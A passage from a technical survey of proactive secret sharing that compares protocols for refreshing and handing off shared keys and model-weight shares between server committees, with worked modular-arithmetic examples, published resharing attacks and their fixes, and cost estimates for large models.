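If an attacker had a large quantum computer, these commitments, like Pedersen's, would still hide the data but would no longer stop a server from cheating. Geihs and colleagues left open whether quantum-resistant vector commitments would be efficient enough.

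### Encrypting the data and refreshing the key

All these schemes refresh the data itself. The owner can avoid this by encrypting the data and sharing only the key, an idea Hugo Krawczyk published for ordinary secret sharing in 1993. They encrypt the weights with a random 32-byte key, spread the encrypted data, or ciphertext, over the servers, and give each server a Shamir share of the key. At each refresh, the servers replace only the key's shares. With three servers, they send each other six numbers plus the checks, regardless of the model's size.

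The ciphertext doesn't have to be secret, so each server can store a piece smaller than the whole. With three servers and t = 1, the owner can cut the ciphertext in half and give one half to server 1, the other to server 2 and their sum to server 3. Any two servers can then restore the ciphertext. This method is called information dispersal, and in general each server stores 1/(t + 1) of the data. The 14 GB model from the first section would take 7 GB on each server, compared with 112 GB for replicated weight shares.

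If the committee changes, the new servers also need pieces of the ciphertext. In the thesis *Secure and Usable Decentralized Storage*, Zhang (2025) treats this as a separate task. Zhang gives a protocol that hands data from one committee to the next without keeping it secret, and then a general method for adding secrecy. Earlier dynamic schemes, by Zhang's account, need communication of

O(n³ℓ + λn³),

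and the new scheme reduces this to

O(ℓ + λn²).

Here n is the number of servers, ℓ is the length of the data in bits, and λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of keys and similar values, typically 128 or 256 bits. The O means the formula gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

With ten servers, the part that depends on the data falls from 1,000 times the data's length to about the data's length, ignoring those factors. The other part, λn², is about 3 kB for λ = 256 and hardly matters for large files. *Asynchronous Dynamic Committee Proactive Secret Sharing for Large Data* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented a scheme for asynchronous networks.

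A thief who moves from server to server can eventually collect the whole ciphertext, because its pieces stay the same from one epoch to the next. But the ciphertext looks like random noise without the key, and the servers refresh the key's shares as they would those of any other secret. After each refresh, the company has to erase only a few bytes per server instead of terabytes.

This protection depends on the cipher. Subbiah and Blough, like Geihs and colleagues, wanted to avoid relying on a cipher for records that must stay secret for many decades. This objection is weaker for model weights, since refreshing their shares over the internet also relies on encryption.

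A more practical weakness of encrypting the weights and refreshing only the key shares is that a thief can spread the work over time. An intruder can copy the ciphertext slowly over several years and then needs to steal only t + 1 key shares of 32 bytes each. No later refresh can undo the theft. To steal refreshed weight shares, the intruder has to copy terabytes from each of t + 1 servers within one epoch, and a company may notice that much outgoing traffic.

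The company could make stolen ciphertext useless by re-encrypting the weights under a new key and erasing all shares of the old one, if the thief hasn't already recovered the old key. But a machine that re-encrypts in the ordinary way has to decrypt the weights first, so an attacker who compromises that one machine during the process could steal the weights.

The same difficulty rules out the method for a model in use, because a server would have to decrypt the weights to run the model. The servers could instead decrypt the weights jointly, without revealing the key or the result to any of them. With AES, that takes thousands of multiplications on shared bits for every 16 bytes, or eight 16-bit weights, and leaves each server with a share as large as the weights themselves.

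Encrypting the data and refreshing the key therefore suits backups, old versions and unreleased models. The weights of a model that answers queries all day have to stay in shares, and the servers have to refresh those shares in full.

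## 2019 to 2026: faster handoffs between changing committees

Blockchains gave cryptographers a new reason to work on handoffs. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and on an open one such as Ethereum these computers can join or leave at any time. Private keys control the money, and nobody can replace a lost key. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that owners had lost the keys to nearly four million bitcoins, then worth more than $14 billion. Many users leave their keys with an exchange, but they must then trust that one exchange. A committee of the blockchain's own computers could instead hold the keys in shares, if it could hand them off as members came and went.

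A blockchain also provides the broadcast channel that the 1995 protocol assumed, since everyone can read what anyone posts. But posting costs money, and at the time each message took about 15 seconds to appear on Ethereum. Maram and colleagues therefore designed CHURP, a handoff in which servers post very little and send everything else directly to each other.

### Raising the threshold during the handoff

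An intruder may control t servers in the old committee and another t in the new one. If all their shares lie on the same polynomial during the handoff, the intruder can recover the secret from these 2t shares. Schultz's mobile scheme prevents this with a separate masking polynomial for every new server. CHURP instead raises the threshold to 2t until the servers have refreshed the shares, so 2t shares are not enough to recover the secret during the handoff.

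The secret is the value B(0, 0) of a polynomial in two variables, with degree t in x and 2t in y. Between handoffs, server i holds the full share B(i, y), and any t + 1 full shares recover the secret. During a handoff, server j holds the reduced share B(x, j), and recovery takes 2t + 1 of those. The two kinds of share overlap, because B(i, j) lies on both B(i, y) and B(x, j). The servers can therefore switch between them by exchanging single values:

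1. Each old server i sends B(i, j) to new server j, for 2t + 1 of the new servers. Each of these works out its reduced share B(x, j) from t + 1 correct values.
2. The same 2t + 1 servers refresh their reduced shares by adding a random polynomial Q(x, y) that is zero at (0, 0).
3. Each of them sends a value of its new reduced share to every member of the new committee. Every member works out its new full share from the 2t + 1 values it receives. The servers then erase the old full shares and all the reduced shares.

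Take t = 1 and the polynomial

B(x, y) = 5 + 5x + 2y + xy + y² + 2xy² (mod 17),

whose value at (0, 0) is the secret, 5. Old server 3 has left, and a new machine takes its number. Servers 1 and 2 stay.

| | New server 1 | New server 2 | New server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from old server 1 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Value from old server 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Reduced share | 8 + 8x | 13 + 15x | 3 + 9x |
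| Random line added | 2 + 3x | 6 + x | 12 + 5x |
| New reduced share | 10 + 11x | 2 + 16x | 15 + 14x |

To make the random lines, the three servers first run the 1995 refresh to get shares of zero, here 2, 6 and 12, which lie on y + y². Each server then uses its share as the constant term of a line and picks its own random slope. Traffic grows as n², compared with n³ in earlier two-variable schemes, where every server created a whole two-variable polynomial and sent parts of it to all the others.

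In the last step, new server 3 receives the values of the three new lines at x = 3, which are 9, 16 and 6. These values determine its full share, a polynomial in y that equals 2 at y = 0. Servers 1 and 2 get full shares that equal 4 and 3 at y = 0. The numbers 4, 3 and 2 are ordinary Shamir shares on the line 5 + 16x, and the secret is still 2 × 4 − 3 = 5.

Suppose an intruder controls old server 1 and new server 3 before the refresh. At worst, the intruder knows the full share B(1, y), the reduced share B(x, 1) from the previous handoff, and the reduced share B(x, 3). The polynomial (x − 1)(y − 1)(y − 3) is zero wherever x = 1, y = 1 or y = 3, so adding any multiple of it to B changes nothing that the intruder has seen. At (0, 0) it equals −3, so adding each of its seventeen multiples to B gives a different secret. All seventeen secrets are equally likely, so the intruder learns nothing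 about the real one. The same argument works for any t. After the refresh, the old shares can't be combined with the new ones, and the threshold can safely return to t.

A full share consists of 2t + 1 numbers instead of one. That hardly matters for a key, but with t = 1 it would triple the storage for model weights.

### CHURP's costs with and without faults

To catch false values, the servers use KZG commitments, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010. One short value commits to a polynomial of any degree, and another proves what the polynomial equals at a given point. Whoever creates the public keys uses a secret number and must then destroy it, because anyone who kept it could prove false values. This step is called a trusted setup. A group can carry it out jointly, and only one member needs to be honest.

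If all servers are honest and messages arrive on time, each of the 2t + 1 servers in the refresh posts one hash, a short fingerprint of its data, on the blockchain, and the traffic sent directly between servers grows as n². If a check fails, the servers start again and post all their messages on the blockchain. The amount posted then grows as n², which Maram and colleagues equate to n³ in ordinary messages. On this slower path, everyone can see who cheats, so the servers can expel them. But the servers never find out who made the fast path fail. An intruder could make it fail at every handoff, behave correctly on the slow path and stay in the committee.

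Both paths need n to be at least 2t + 1. An optional check tests whether the KZG commitments have failed, and if so the servers switch to a version without them, which needs n to be at least 3t + 1. The check relies on g^s, which the servers post at the start. This may be harmless for a signing key, because g^s is often the public key anyway, but it would expose a model weight, as Feldman's commitments would.

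A committee also needs spare members, because at least 2t + 1 of the old servers must remain when the handoff begins. If t = 10 and up to a fifth of the members leave in an epoch, the committee needs 26 servers instead of 21.

Maram and colleagues tested the fast path on up to about 1,000 Amazon c5.large machines, each with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. A handoff of one 256-bit secret took about three minutes with 1,001 servers. With about 100 servers, it took 2.9 seconds in a single region and 4.5 seconds across North America, Europe and Asia. The 100-server handoff needed 2.3 MB of traffic, compared with 5.3 GB for Schultz's scheme. But the membership stayed the same during the tests, and a trusted machine replaced the blockchain, so the times exclude the wait for postings to appear. By their formula, three servers would exchange about 3 kB for each 32-byte secret, mostly proofs.

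### Opening a masked secret

A single slow server is enough to push CHURP onto its expensive path. In 2023, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, in *Long Live The Honey Badger*, presented a handoff for asynchronous networks whose cost grows no faster when servers crash or cheat. It needs at least 3t + 1 servers in each committee. For large batches of secrets, it uses a random mask:

1. The two committees create a random number u that nobody knows. Each committee holds its own independent Shamir shares of u.
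2. Each old server adds its share of u to its share of the secret s. The old committee opens the sum, s + u, and sends it to the new committee.
3. Each new server subtracts its share of u from s + u. The result is its new share of s.

Suppose two committees of four servers use this method with t = 1. The secret is 5 and the mask is 9, modulo 17.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
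| Old share of the secret (5 + 5x) | 10 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Old committee's share of the mask (9 + 4x) | 13 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum | 6 | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| New committee's share of the mask (9 + 2x) | 11 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| New share of the secret | 3 | 1 | 16 | 14 |

The sums are on the line 14 + 9x, so the opened value is 14. New server 1 computes 14 − 11 = 3, and new server 2 computes 14 − 13 = 1. These new shares are on the line 5 + 15x, whose value at x = 0 is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If one old server sends a false sum, the other three sums are still on one line, so the honest servers can find the right value without any commitment.

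The opened 14 reveals nothing by itself, because each secret from 0 to 16 pairs with exactly one mask to give 14. An intruder in old server 1 and new server 2 also knows the 10 and the 13 from the old server, the 13 and the 1 from the new one, and the whole line 14 + 9x. If the secret were 0, the mask would be 14, the old shares of the secret would lie on 10x, and the old mask shares would lie on the difference, 14 − x, which equals 13 at x = 1. The new mask shares would lie on the line through 14 at x = 0 and 13 at x = 2. This is consistent with everything the intruder knows, but so is each of the other sixteen possible secrets.

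Each secret needs its own mask, because reusing one for two weights would reveal the difference between them, as with Subbiah and Blough's system secret. Most of the work goes into making these masks. Each server in the old committee draws random numbers and shares each one with both committees. The servers agree on n − t of these contributions, since the rest may never arrive, and mix them with a hyper-invertible matrix like the one in Baron and colleagues' packed scheme. Up to t of these n − t contributions may come from compromised servers, so the mixing yields n − 2t masks.

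Yurek and colleagues also offer a version that tolerates more leaked shares than cheating servers. With four servers, it tolerates one that cheats, and any two shares together reveal nothing, so a thief has to steal three. This would suit a company that worries more about theft than sabotage, but the traffic per secret grows as n² even in large batches.

### Hashes instead of commitments

Commitments take up much of the handoff time in CHURP and Long Live The Honey Badger. *Building Giant Threshold Cryptosystems with Lightweight Cryptography* (Kate, 2026) reports that a hash takes 0.7 microseconds, an exponentiation about 70, and a pairing, the operation that checks a KZG proof, about 600. However, servers can combine commitments to two values to get a commitment to their sum, which they can't do with hashes, so protocols built on hashes need another way to check shares that servers have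 added or recomputed.

*GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mask-and-open handoff but checks it with hashes and symmetric encryption, in which both ends of a link use the same key. The main danger is that a server contributes one number to the old committee's mask and a different number to the new committee's. The masks would then differ, and the handoff would change the secret.

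Suppose a compromised server shares 9 with the old committee and 10 with the new one. It must also share a second random number, say 3, with both. The servers then derive a challenge r by hashing the data that this server has already sent, and each committee opens r times the first number plus the second. If r is 6, the old committee gets 6 × 9 + 3 = 6 modulo 17, and the new one gets 6 × 10 + 3 = 12. The results differ, so the servers reject the contribution. The compromised server could have passed by giving the new committee 14 as its second number, because 6 × 10 + 14 is also 6 modulo 17. But that works only for r = 6, and changing the second number changes r. The random second number keeps an honest server's contribution secret.

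One such test covers a whole batch, with a separate challenge for each number. The modulus has to be large because a cheater can try many sets of numbers in private before sending one. With the 61-bit modulus that suits neural networks, about 2⁶¹ tries would be enough to find a set that passes, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The servers could instead draw the challenge jointly after the numbers arrive, as Xing and colleagues also describe, but this requires extra messages.

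A similar test shows each server whether its shares lie on a polynomial of the right degree. If a sender has cheated, some honest servers may be left without valid shares, and the others must help them. In earlier protocols with low traffic, the helpers send values computed from their own shares, and the receivers check these with commitments. In GoSSamer, the helpers forward only values that came directly from the sender, each with a short proof that it matches the sender's published hash. This reveals the cheater's numbers, but the masks stay secret because they also contain honest servers' numbers.

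The other change reduces the traffic between committees. In the earlier protocol, according to Xing and colleagues, every old server sends its masked share of every secret to every new server. With 31 servers in each committee, that is 961 numbers per secret. Yurek and colleagues had reported that traffic in their most efficient version grows as n per secret, while Xing and colleagues count n² between the committees. In GoSSamer, the old servers first exchange values among themselves to pack t + 1 masked secrets into one polynomial. Each old server then sends each new server one value of that polynomial. With t = 10, the 961 numbers sent between committees carry 11 secrets instead of one, though the old servers also exchange about 961 numbers among themselves. Packing does not weaken secrecy here, because the masked secrets are about to become public anyway.

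With large batches, this makes the total traffic per secret grow only as n. Each batch has a fixed overhead that grows as n⁴ log n, so it needs roughly n³ log n secrets to bring the overhead per secret down to order n. For 31 servers, that is on the order of 100,000 secrets, which is a lot for a key service but very few for a model.

### Speed and quantum resistance

Xing and colleagues ran GoSSamer and the protocol of Yurek and colleagues on Amazon t3.large machines, each with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, in California, Paris, Seoul and Singapore. Handing over 30,000 secrets between committees of 31 servers took 71.8 seconds with GoSSamer and 1,417.9 seconds with the other protocol. With committees of ten, GoSSamer peaked at 1,994 secrets per second, compared with 85 for the other protocol. Even at GoSSamer's peak rate, seven billion weights handled one at a time would take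 about 40 days.

Xing and colleagues also extended GoSSamer to tolerate more leaked shares than cheating servers. For 300 secrets and four servers, a handoff took 5.4 seconds, compared with 151 seconds for the earlier protocol. But the extension publishes g raised to the power of each share. Anyone could combine those values into g^s, where s is the secret, so the extension isn't safe for single weights.

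The protocol by Bandarupalli and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, also uses hashes and symmetric encryption. They report a delay 22.1 times shorter than that of the best earlier protocol. Their traffic per secret also grows in proportion to n in large batches. According to Xing and colleagues, their protocol needs more message rounds as the committee grows, while GoSSamer needs a constant number. Extra rounds add the most delay when the servers are far apart. The two protocols were tested with different batch and committee sizes, so the results don't show which is faster.

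Both protocols resist quantum attack because, unlike the commitments, they don't rely on the discrete logarithm problem. With a large quantum computer, a server could forge KZG proofs, and anyone could compute the secret from the g^s that CHURP posts. The best general quantum attack on well-designed hashes and symmetric ciphers only speeds up search, roughly halving the effective key length, so 256-bit keys leave a wide margin. Xing and colleagues prove their protocol secure against an attacker who may have a quantum computer, in a model that treats the hash as a random function.

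This protection doesn't extend to the private links between servers, which need their own quantum-resistant encryption. Xing and colleagues also assume that the attacker chooses which servers to compromise before each epoch begins, but a real intruder can choose the next target after seeing how a handoff is going.

### When most handoffs go well

*Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts CHURP's idea of a low-traffic normal case to asynchronous networks. If every server is honest and messages arrive promptly, the traffic for one secret grows as n². Otherwise it grows as n³, as in the earlier asynchronous protocol for single secrets. For committees of 4 to 400, Hu and colleagues estimate 19 to 100 times less traffic than that protocol in the good case and 8 to 14 times less in the worst. On Amazon's servers, a handoff took 1.9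 seconds with 4 servers and 8 seconds with 64. The basic version needs a trusted setup, but they describe two ways to avoid it.

| Protocol | Servers needed to tolerate t compromised | Network | Growth of total traffic per secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maram and colleagues | 2t + 1 | Messages arrive within a known time | n² without faults, n³ with faults |
| Yurek and colleagues | 3t + 1 | Asynchronous | n³ for a single secret; in large batches n², or n with a trusted setup (n² by Xing and colleagues' count) |
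| Xing and colleagues | 3t + 1 | Asynchronous | n in large batches |
| Bandarupalli and colleagues | 3t + 1 | Asynchronous | n in large batches |
| Hu and colleagues | At least 3t + 1 | Asynchronous | n² without faults or delays, n³ in the worst case |

These growth rates matter little for a company with three or four servers, because n² is then only three or four times n. The choice of checks matters more. GoSSamer's hashes take much less computation than commitments, and its batches suit a model with billions of weights, but a company with three servers would need to add a fourth.

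### Fewer messages and shorter epochs

In all these protocols, each server communicates with every other server. *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* (Falk, Noble and Rabin, 2023) showed that a refresh within a fixed committee can work if each server messages only a constant number of neighbours, however large the committee is.

In the simplest version, the servers hold additive shares and refresh them by resharing, but each server sends parts of its share only to its neighbours. An intruder can work out an honest server's new share by compromising all the servers that send parts to it. To limit how many servers this can happen to, Falk and colleagues choose the neighbours with an expander graph, a network with few links in which every small group still has many neighbours outside it. An intruder may learn the shares of a few honest servers this way, but the rest stay well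 enough connected from one epoch to the next to keep the secret hidden.

This version tolerates a fixed fraction of compromised servers, but a single cheating server can ruin the secret. The version that also withstands cheating needs slightly more than 2t² servers to tolerate t compromised ones. A committee of 100 can therefore tolerate at most seven compromised servers per epoch, compared with 49 in the 1995 protocol. Falk and colleagues argue that the lower traffic allows much shorter epochs, which give an attacker less time to break into servers.

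Suppose ten neighbours were enough and the messages were equally long. Each of the 100 servers would send ten messages instead of 99, so the committee could refresh every 17 hours instead of every week with the same traffic. The limit would change from 49 break-ins a week, or seven a day, to seven every 17 hours, or almost ten a day. The committee would be safer against an intruder who works steadily, but much less safe against a software flaw that opens many servers at once. With three or four servers, limiting the number of neighbours gains nothing, since each server has only two or three others to send to.

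Frequent refreshes also mean frequent key changes. Falk and colleagues give each server a small device, such as a YubiKey, that signs messages without revealing its key. After each restart, the server creates new encryption keys and has the device sign them. Two servers can then set up a link with only a short exchange, without a joint signing key.

### Changing members during a handoff

In CHURP, the old committee can keep using the secret until the new one takes over, so a handoff doesn't have to interrupt the service. But the handoff takes several rounds of messages, and its participants have to stay until it ends. If one of the 2t + 1 servers that hold reduced shares leaves early, the fast path fails.

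Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Dynamic Verifiable Secret Sharing and its Application to DPSS*, called this period a "quiescent window" and proposed removing it. In their design, the committee could change in every round, and the old servers would pass on their shares in a single round of messages. The scheme would tolerate t compromised servers out of 3t + 1 without a trusted setup, on a network where messages arrive on time. Desmedt and Jajodia's resharing already takes one round, but its new servers can't tell whether the subshares are correct. The hard part is checking the subshares in the same round while the members change. Li and colleagues withdrew the paper on 28 January 2026, 23 days after submitting it, so it doesn't establish that such a handoff is possible.

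## 2020 to 2026: share refresh in running services

Some blockchain services already run handoffs like these, but the secrets they protect are signing keys, typically 32 bytes long. Such a service could replace its key instead of resharing it, though this can be inconvenient. *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet would have to move the money to a new address, and a committee that approves new blockchain entries would have to get every participant to update their software. Replacing a model's weights would be harder, because the company would have to retrain the model.

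### The Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a network of machines, called nodes, that runs programs for its users. It groups its nodes into subnets, and each subnet acts as a committee that holds signing keys in shares. Its documentation page *Chain-key cryptography* lists three master keys for production use, from which the nodes derive a separate key for every program. The three keys take up 96 bytes in total, while one additive share of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 56 GB, almost 600 million times as much.

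Jens Groth, a cryptographer at DFINITY, the foundation behind the network, published the resharing protocol for the subnets' own keys in 2021. As in Desmedt and Jajodia's method, each old node splits its share among the new nodes, but the nodes exchange their subshares in public:

1. Each old node encrypts every subshare for the new node that should receive it. It publishes all of them in one package, with commitments to its polynomial and a proof that the encrypted numbers match the commitments.
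2. The other nodes check the proof without decrypting anything. They also compare one of the commitments with a value from the previous resharing, which shows whether the old node split its real share.
3. The nodes agree on a set of valid packages through their blockchain. Each new node decrypts its subshares from those packages and combines them into its new share.

Here every node can reject a bad package before anyone uses it. The 1995 protocol needed an accusation procedure because only the receiver could tell whether a value was wrong.

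Publishing the packages also lets an intruder copy them and wait. If a node used the same private key for years, an intruder who broke in later could decrypt all the subshares the node had received and work out its old shares. Groth's protocol prevents this with forward-secure encryption. As with Schultz's forward-secure signatures, the private key changes irreversibly each epoch while the public key stays the same, so a private key stolen later can't open older packages. But an intruder who copies the current private key can calculate the later ones, so a cleaned node still needs a new key pair. A large quantum computer could also open the recorded packages.

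According to the Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, resharing works on an asynchronous network even if up to a third of a subnet's nodes have crashed or are compromised. Groth and Shoup's *Design and analysis of a distributed ECDSA signing service* (2022) presents a separate protocol, with a similar limit, for the keys that sign Bitcoin transactions, but only sketches how to make it proactive. The production keys are on subnets of at least 34 nodes. On a 34-node subnet, the protocol tolerates 11 compromised nodes, and a thief needs 12 shares to steal a key.

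A subnet reshares its keys when nodes join or leave. The documentation describes removed nodes' shares as useless afterwards. As in any handoff, this is true only if enough of the old nodes have erased their shares, since any 12 shares from the same epoch are still enough to recover the key.

### Counting the members who leave

On Ethereum, validators vote on new blockchain entries. Each has a signing key and a deposit that it can lose for misbehaving. Obol develops software that lets several operators run one validator together, each holding a share of its key. In a design from Obol and Nethermind, another blockchain company, aragirtas proposed a regular refresh of these shares, based on the same resharing method. A particular concern in the proposal is operators who leave, since they no longer have a deposit at stake and might sell their old shares.

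Suppose a cluster has four operators, any three shares recover the key, and one operator may be malicious. If two of the others leave and keep their shares, they and the malicious operator can recover the key, so only one of the original four can safely leave. In general, if t + 1 shares recover the key and f operators may be malicious, at most t − f members of any one committee can ever safely leave.

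Before an operator leaves, the remaining operators check this limit for every past committee, because shares from the first committee can still be combined even after ten handoffs. If the departure would break the limit, they shut down the validator and withdraw the deposit, so anyone who combines the old shares can steal little.

A company can't do the same with a model, because stolen weights keep their value after the service closes. With three servers and t = 1, the rule would let only one of the first three cloud providers ever leave, even if none was malicious. To replace all three, the company would have to rely on them to erase their shares.

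### What operators publish about timing

The Internet Computer's page on chain-key cryptography gives membership changes as the reason for resharing, but doesn't state how often resharing happens or how removed nodes erase their shares. If a service reshared only when its membership changed, an intruder would have until the next change to collect shares.

For Obol's clusters, aragirtas says time limits should be long enough that an attacker can't easily block a refresh by flooding the operators with traffic, but short enough to keep stolen shares from accumulating. Ripple, a payments company that also sells a custody wallet, says resharing makes previously compromised shares obsolete. This works only if resharing happens before a thief has enough shares, so an outsider can't judge the protection without knowing how often Ripple's shares are refreshed.

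### How a resharing can destroy a key

A refresh can also fail in a way that loses the secret. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) described such an attack on tss-lib, an open-source library for signing with shared keys. *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2020) had reported that major organisations used the affected software in their wallets.

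In the library's resharing protocol, each server split its share and sent out the subshares, and each receiver checked the subshares it got using Feldman's equation. The receiver overwrote its old share if they all passed, and otherwise stopped and kept the old one. In both cases it acted without waiting for the other servers' results.

Suppose three servers hold the shares 10, 15 and 3 on the line 5 + 5x modulo 17. Each server multiplies its share by its Lagrange coefficient (3, −3 and 1, respectively) and then splits the result, so the receivers only have to add the pieces they get.

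| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Subshare from server 1 (13 + 2x) | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Subshare from server 2 (6 + 4x) | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Subshare from server 3 (3 + 8x) | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| New share | 2 | 16 | 13 |

The new shares should lie on the line 5 + 14x. An intruder who controls server 3 can prevent this with a single false number:

1. Server 3 sends server 1 the correct subshare, 11, but sends server 2 a 7 instead of a 2.
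2. Server 1 finds no error. It calculates its new share, 2, and overwrites the old one, 10.
3. Server 2 finds that the 7 fails the check. It stops and keeps its old share, 15.

The two honest servers now hold shares from different lines. Server 1 has 2 from the new line, and server 2 has 15 from the old one. Combining them gives 2 × 2 − 15 = 6 (mod 17), which is not the secret. The intruder still has both of server 3's shares. Combining the old one with server 2's share, or the new one with server 1's, would recover the secret. The intruder hasn't learned the secret but can demand a ransom for it, because the secret is lost if server 3 disappears.

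Aumasson and Shlomovits add that in some cases the attacker can succeed by corrupting selected messages on the network, without controlling a server. A network fault could do the same damage.

In *Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation*, Shlomovits and Aumasson show the attack on additive shares. Suppose the shares are 3, 12 and 7, whose sum is 5 modulo 17. The third server is supposed to send the other two servers numbers that cancel out, such as 6 and 11. If the first server adds its 6 and the second rejects its number, the shares become 9, 12 and 7, and their sum is 11. Only the third server knows that subtracting 6 recovers the original sum.

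With Shamir shares, the attack works if the attacker can divide the honest servers into two groups of at most t each. A committee of 3t + 1 servers has at least 2t + 1 honest ones, so after one attack, one group still has the t + 1 shares needed to recover the secret. But an attacker who repeats the attack at the next resharing may split that group too, unless the servers left behind have caught up by then.

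### The missing confirmation

The maintainers fixed the flaw by adding a final round of messages. According to BNB Chain's release note, *github bnb-chain/tss-lib v1.1.0*, each new member now sends a confirmation to all old and new members, and nobody saves a new share until they have received confirmations from all the other new members. In the example, server 2 would not confirm, so server 1 would keep its old share, 10.

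The attack then makes the resharing fail for all servers, which preserves the key but leaves the old shares in use. A single server can keep blocking the refresh, which lengthens the epoch just as delayed messages do, so the operator has to find and remove that server.

The confirmation round is also open to attack. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING’s Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) examined the Dutch bank's implementation of the same kind of signing protocol, including the confirmation round. It describes four members, A to D, who want to add a fifth, E, with any three shares enough to sign. E is malicious and sends a confirmation to A and B but a rejection to C and D. A and B move to their new shares and delete the old ones, while C and D keep their old shares. Neither pair can sign without a third matching share. E never held an old share but has a new one that matches those of A and B,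 so the group can now sign only with E's cooperation.

ING had implemented the fix correctly, but the fix assumes a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone. Sending each member a separate message doesn't guarantee that.

Two years later, a fix to another part of tss-lib almost brought the original problem back. Hess (2023), in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*, reviewed changes by Thesis, a company with its own version of the library. Thesis had added a check to the final confirmation round, so a server could fail the check after others had already accepted the new shares. Hess caught the error, and Thesis added another round only for confirmations.

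Hess concludes that a general solution requires full Byzantine consensus, in which all honest servers reach the same decision even if others send false messages. The Internet Computer's blockchain provides this, and the design for Obol's clusters uses consensus to choose the subshares and decide when to switch. Pivot's two rounds of signed messages serve the same purpose but rely on a broadcast channel.

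### When every check succeeds

Even if all the servers agree, the new shares may not work. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant can secretly raise the threshold. Suppose server 3 uses 3 + 8x + x³ instead of the line 3 + 8x in the resharing above, and publishes a commitment to each coefficient. If the receivers use all the commitments in Feldman's check, every subshare passes. The receivers then confirm the new shares and erase their old ones.

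The shares are now 3, 7 and 6, on a polynomial of degree 3. Recovering the secret would take four shares, but there are only three servers. Combining all three shares as before gives 11 instead of 5. The intruder in server 3 knows the extra term and can remove it, but the honest servers can't.

The fix is to reject any list of commitments that doesn't have exactly the expected length. Trail of Bits found ten implementations without this check, all in protocols for creating new keys, and no vulnerable resharing code. The damage would be much worse in resharing, because an existing key, unlike a new key, may already control a lot of money.

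A missing check can also expose the key. Shlomovits and Aumasson describe a wallet with two shareholders whose refresh used a proof that took less computation than the original protocol's but didn't fully verify an encrypted share that one shareholder sent the other. An attacker who controlled one shareholder could alternate refreshes with attempts to sign and learn more about the other's share from each success or failure, so refreshing more often gave the attacker more chances.

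A signing service can catch many of these errors by making a test signature with the new shares before erasing the old ones. A language model's servers could run a test prompt. This would reveal a failed refresh of the whole model but probably not a small act of sabotage, since a wrong value in one weight might not change the answer.

### Keeping a model from being lost

Even an ordinary crash could leave a mixture of old and new weight shares. A server can replace a 32-byte share in a single step, but it may lose power halfway through replacing terabytes, so it needs a record of which blocks it has replaced. The safest course is to keep the complete old share until all servers have agreed to switch. For the seven-billion-parameter model with replicated sharing, each server would then need 224 GB during a refresh instead of 112 GB. An intruder who broke in during the refresh could copy both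 versions.

Aumasson and Shlomovits warn that splitting a key among several parties doesn't replace reliable backups. The same applies to a model if its weight shares are the only copy. A developer will often have the original weights from training, so a failed refresh would interrupt the service without destroying the model. But a thief could then steal that copy instead of attacking the servers. Storing it offline makes theft harder, but anyone who obtains the disk has the whole model.

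The company could encrypt the offline copy and split only the key among several people or sites, as described earlier for stored models. Refreshing the servers' shares doesn't change the weights, so the encrypted copy would never go out of date, but the key's shares would need refreshing too.

Refreshing shares is difficult if they are on devices in safes. In *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues studied refreshes in which some devices stay offline and catch up later. They built a practical protocol for wallets in which any two devices can sign. They also studied "unanimous erasure", which requires that the honest devices either all erase their old shares or all keep them. For higher thresholds, they proved that no protocol in the standard model can guarantee this if most of the devices online during the refresh may be compromised. A company that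 wants a higher threshold for its backup key would therefore have to bring enough devices online for most of them to be honest, though the others could stay in their safes and catch up later.

The Internet Computer instead keeps a live backup of each master key by resharing it to a second subnet, which can take over if the first fails. No machine holds the whole key, and a thief can't combine shares from the two subnets, but the backup gives the thief a second subnet to attack. Backing up a model this way would require a second set of servers, each storing and refreshing a full-size share. If both sets ran the same refresh program, the same bug could destroy the shares on both.

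## 2020 to 2026: the cost of refreshing a large model's weight shares

Existing services refresh only short keys, and nobody appears to have published a system that refreshes the weight shares of a model in service. The sizes and times below are therefore calculated rather than measured, for a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights on three servers, at 8 bytes for each shared number. An additive share of this model is 8 TB, and a replicated share is 16 TB.

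The example model is also hypothetical. *From Models to Services* names PUMA as the first system to run a seven-billion-parameter model on shares, and the example model is more than 140 times larger.

### Sending the masks

To refresh additive shares directly, each server draws three random numbers for every weight, chosen so that they add up to zero. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other servers. Every server then has three numbers for each weight, and their total is the mask it adds to its share.

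Each server sends 8 TB to each of the other two, or 16 TB in all, and receives the same amount. At 100 gigabits per second, that takes about 21 minutes. Servers at different cloud providers may have much slower links. At the 400 megabits per second that Dong and colleagues assumed for a wide-area network, the refresh would take 3.7 days. For a seven-billion-parameter model, each server would send 112 GB, which takes nine seconds on the fast link and 37 minutes on the slow one.

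### Growing the masks from seeds

The servers can avoid almost all this traffic, because two servers with the same short key can each produce the same long string of random-looking numbers. The refresh then works like this:

1. Each pair of servers agrees on a new 16-byte seed over its private link.
2. Both servers expand the seed into an 8 TB string. They can do this by encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES, using the seed as the key. Each 16-byte result supplies numbers for two weights.
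3. For each weight, the lower-numbered server of the pair adds the number from the string to its share, and the higher-numbered server subtracts it.
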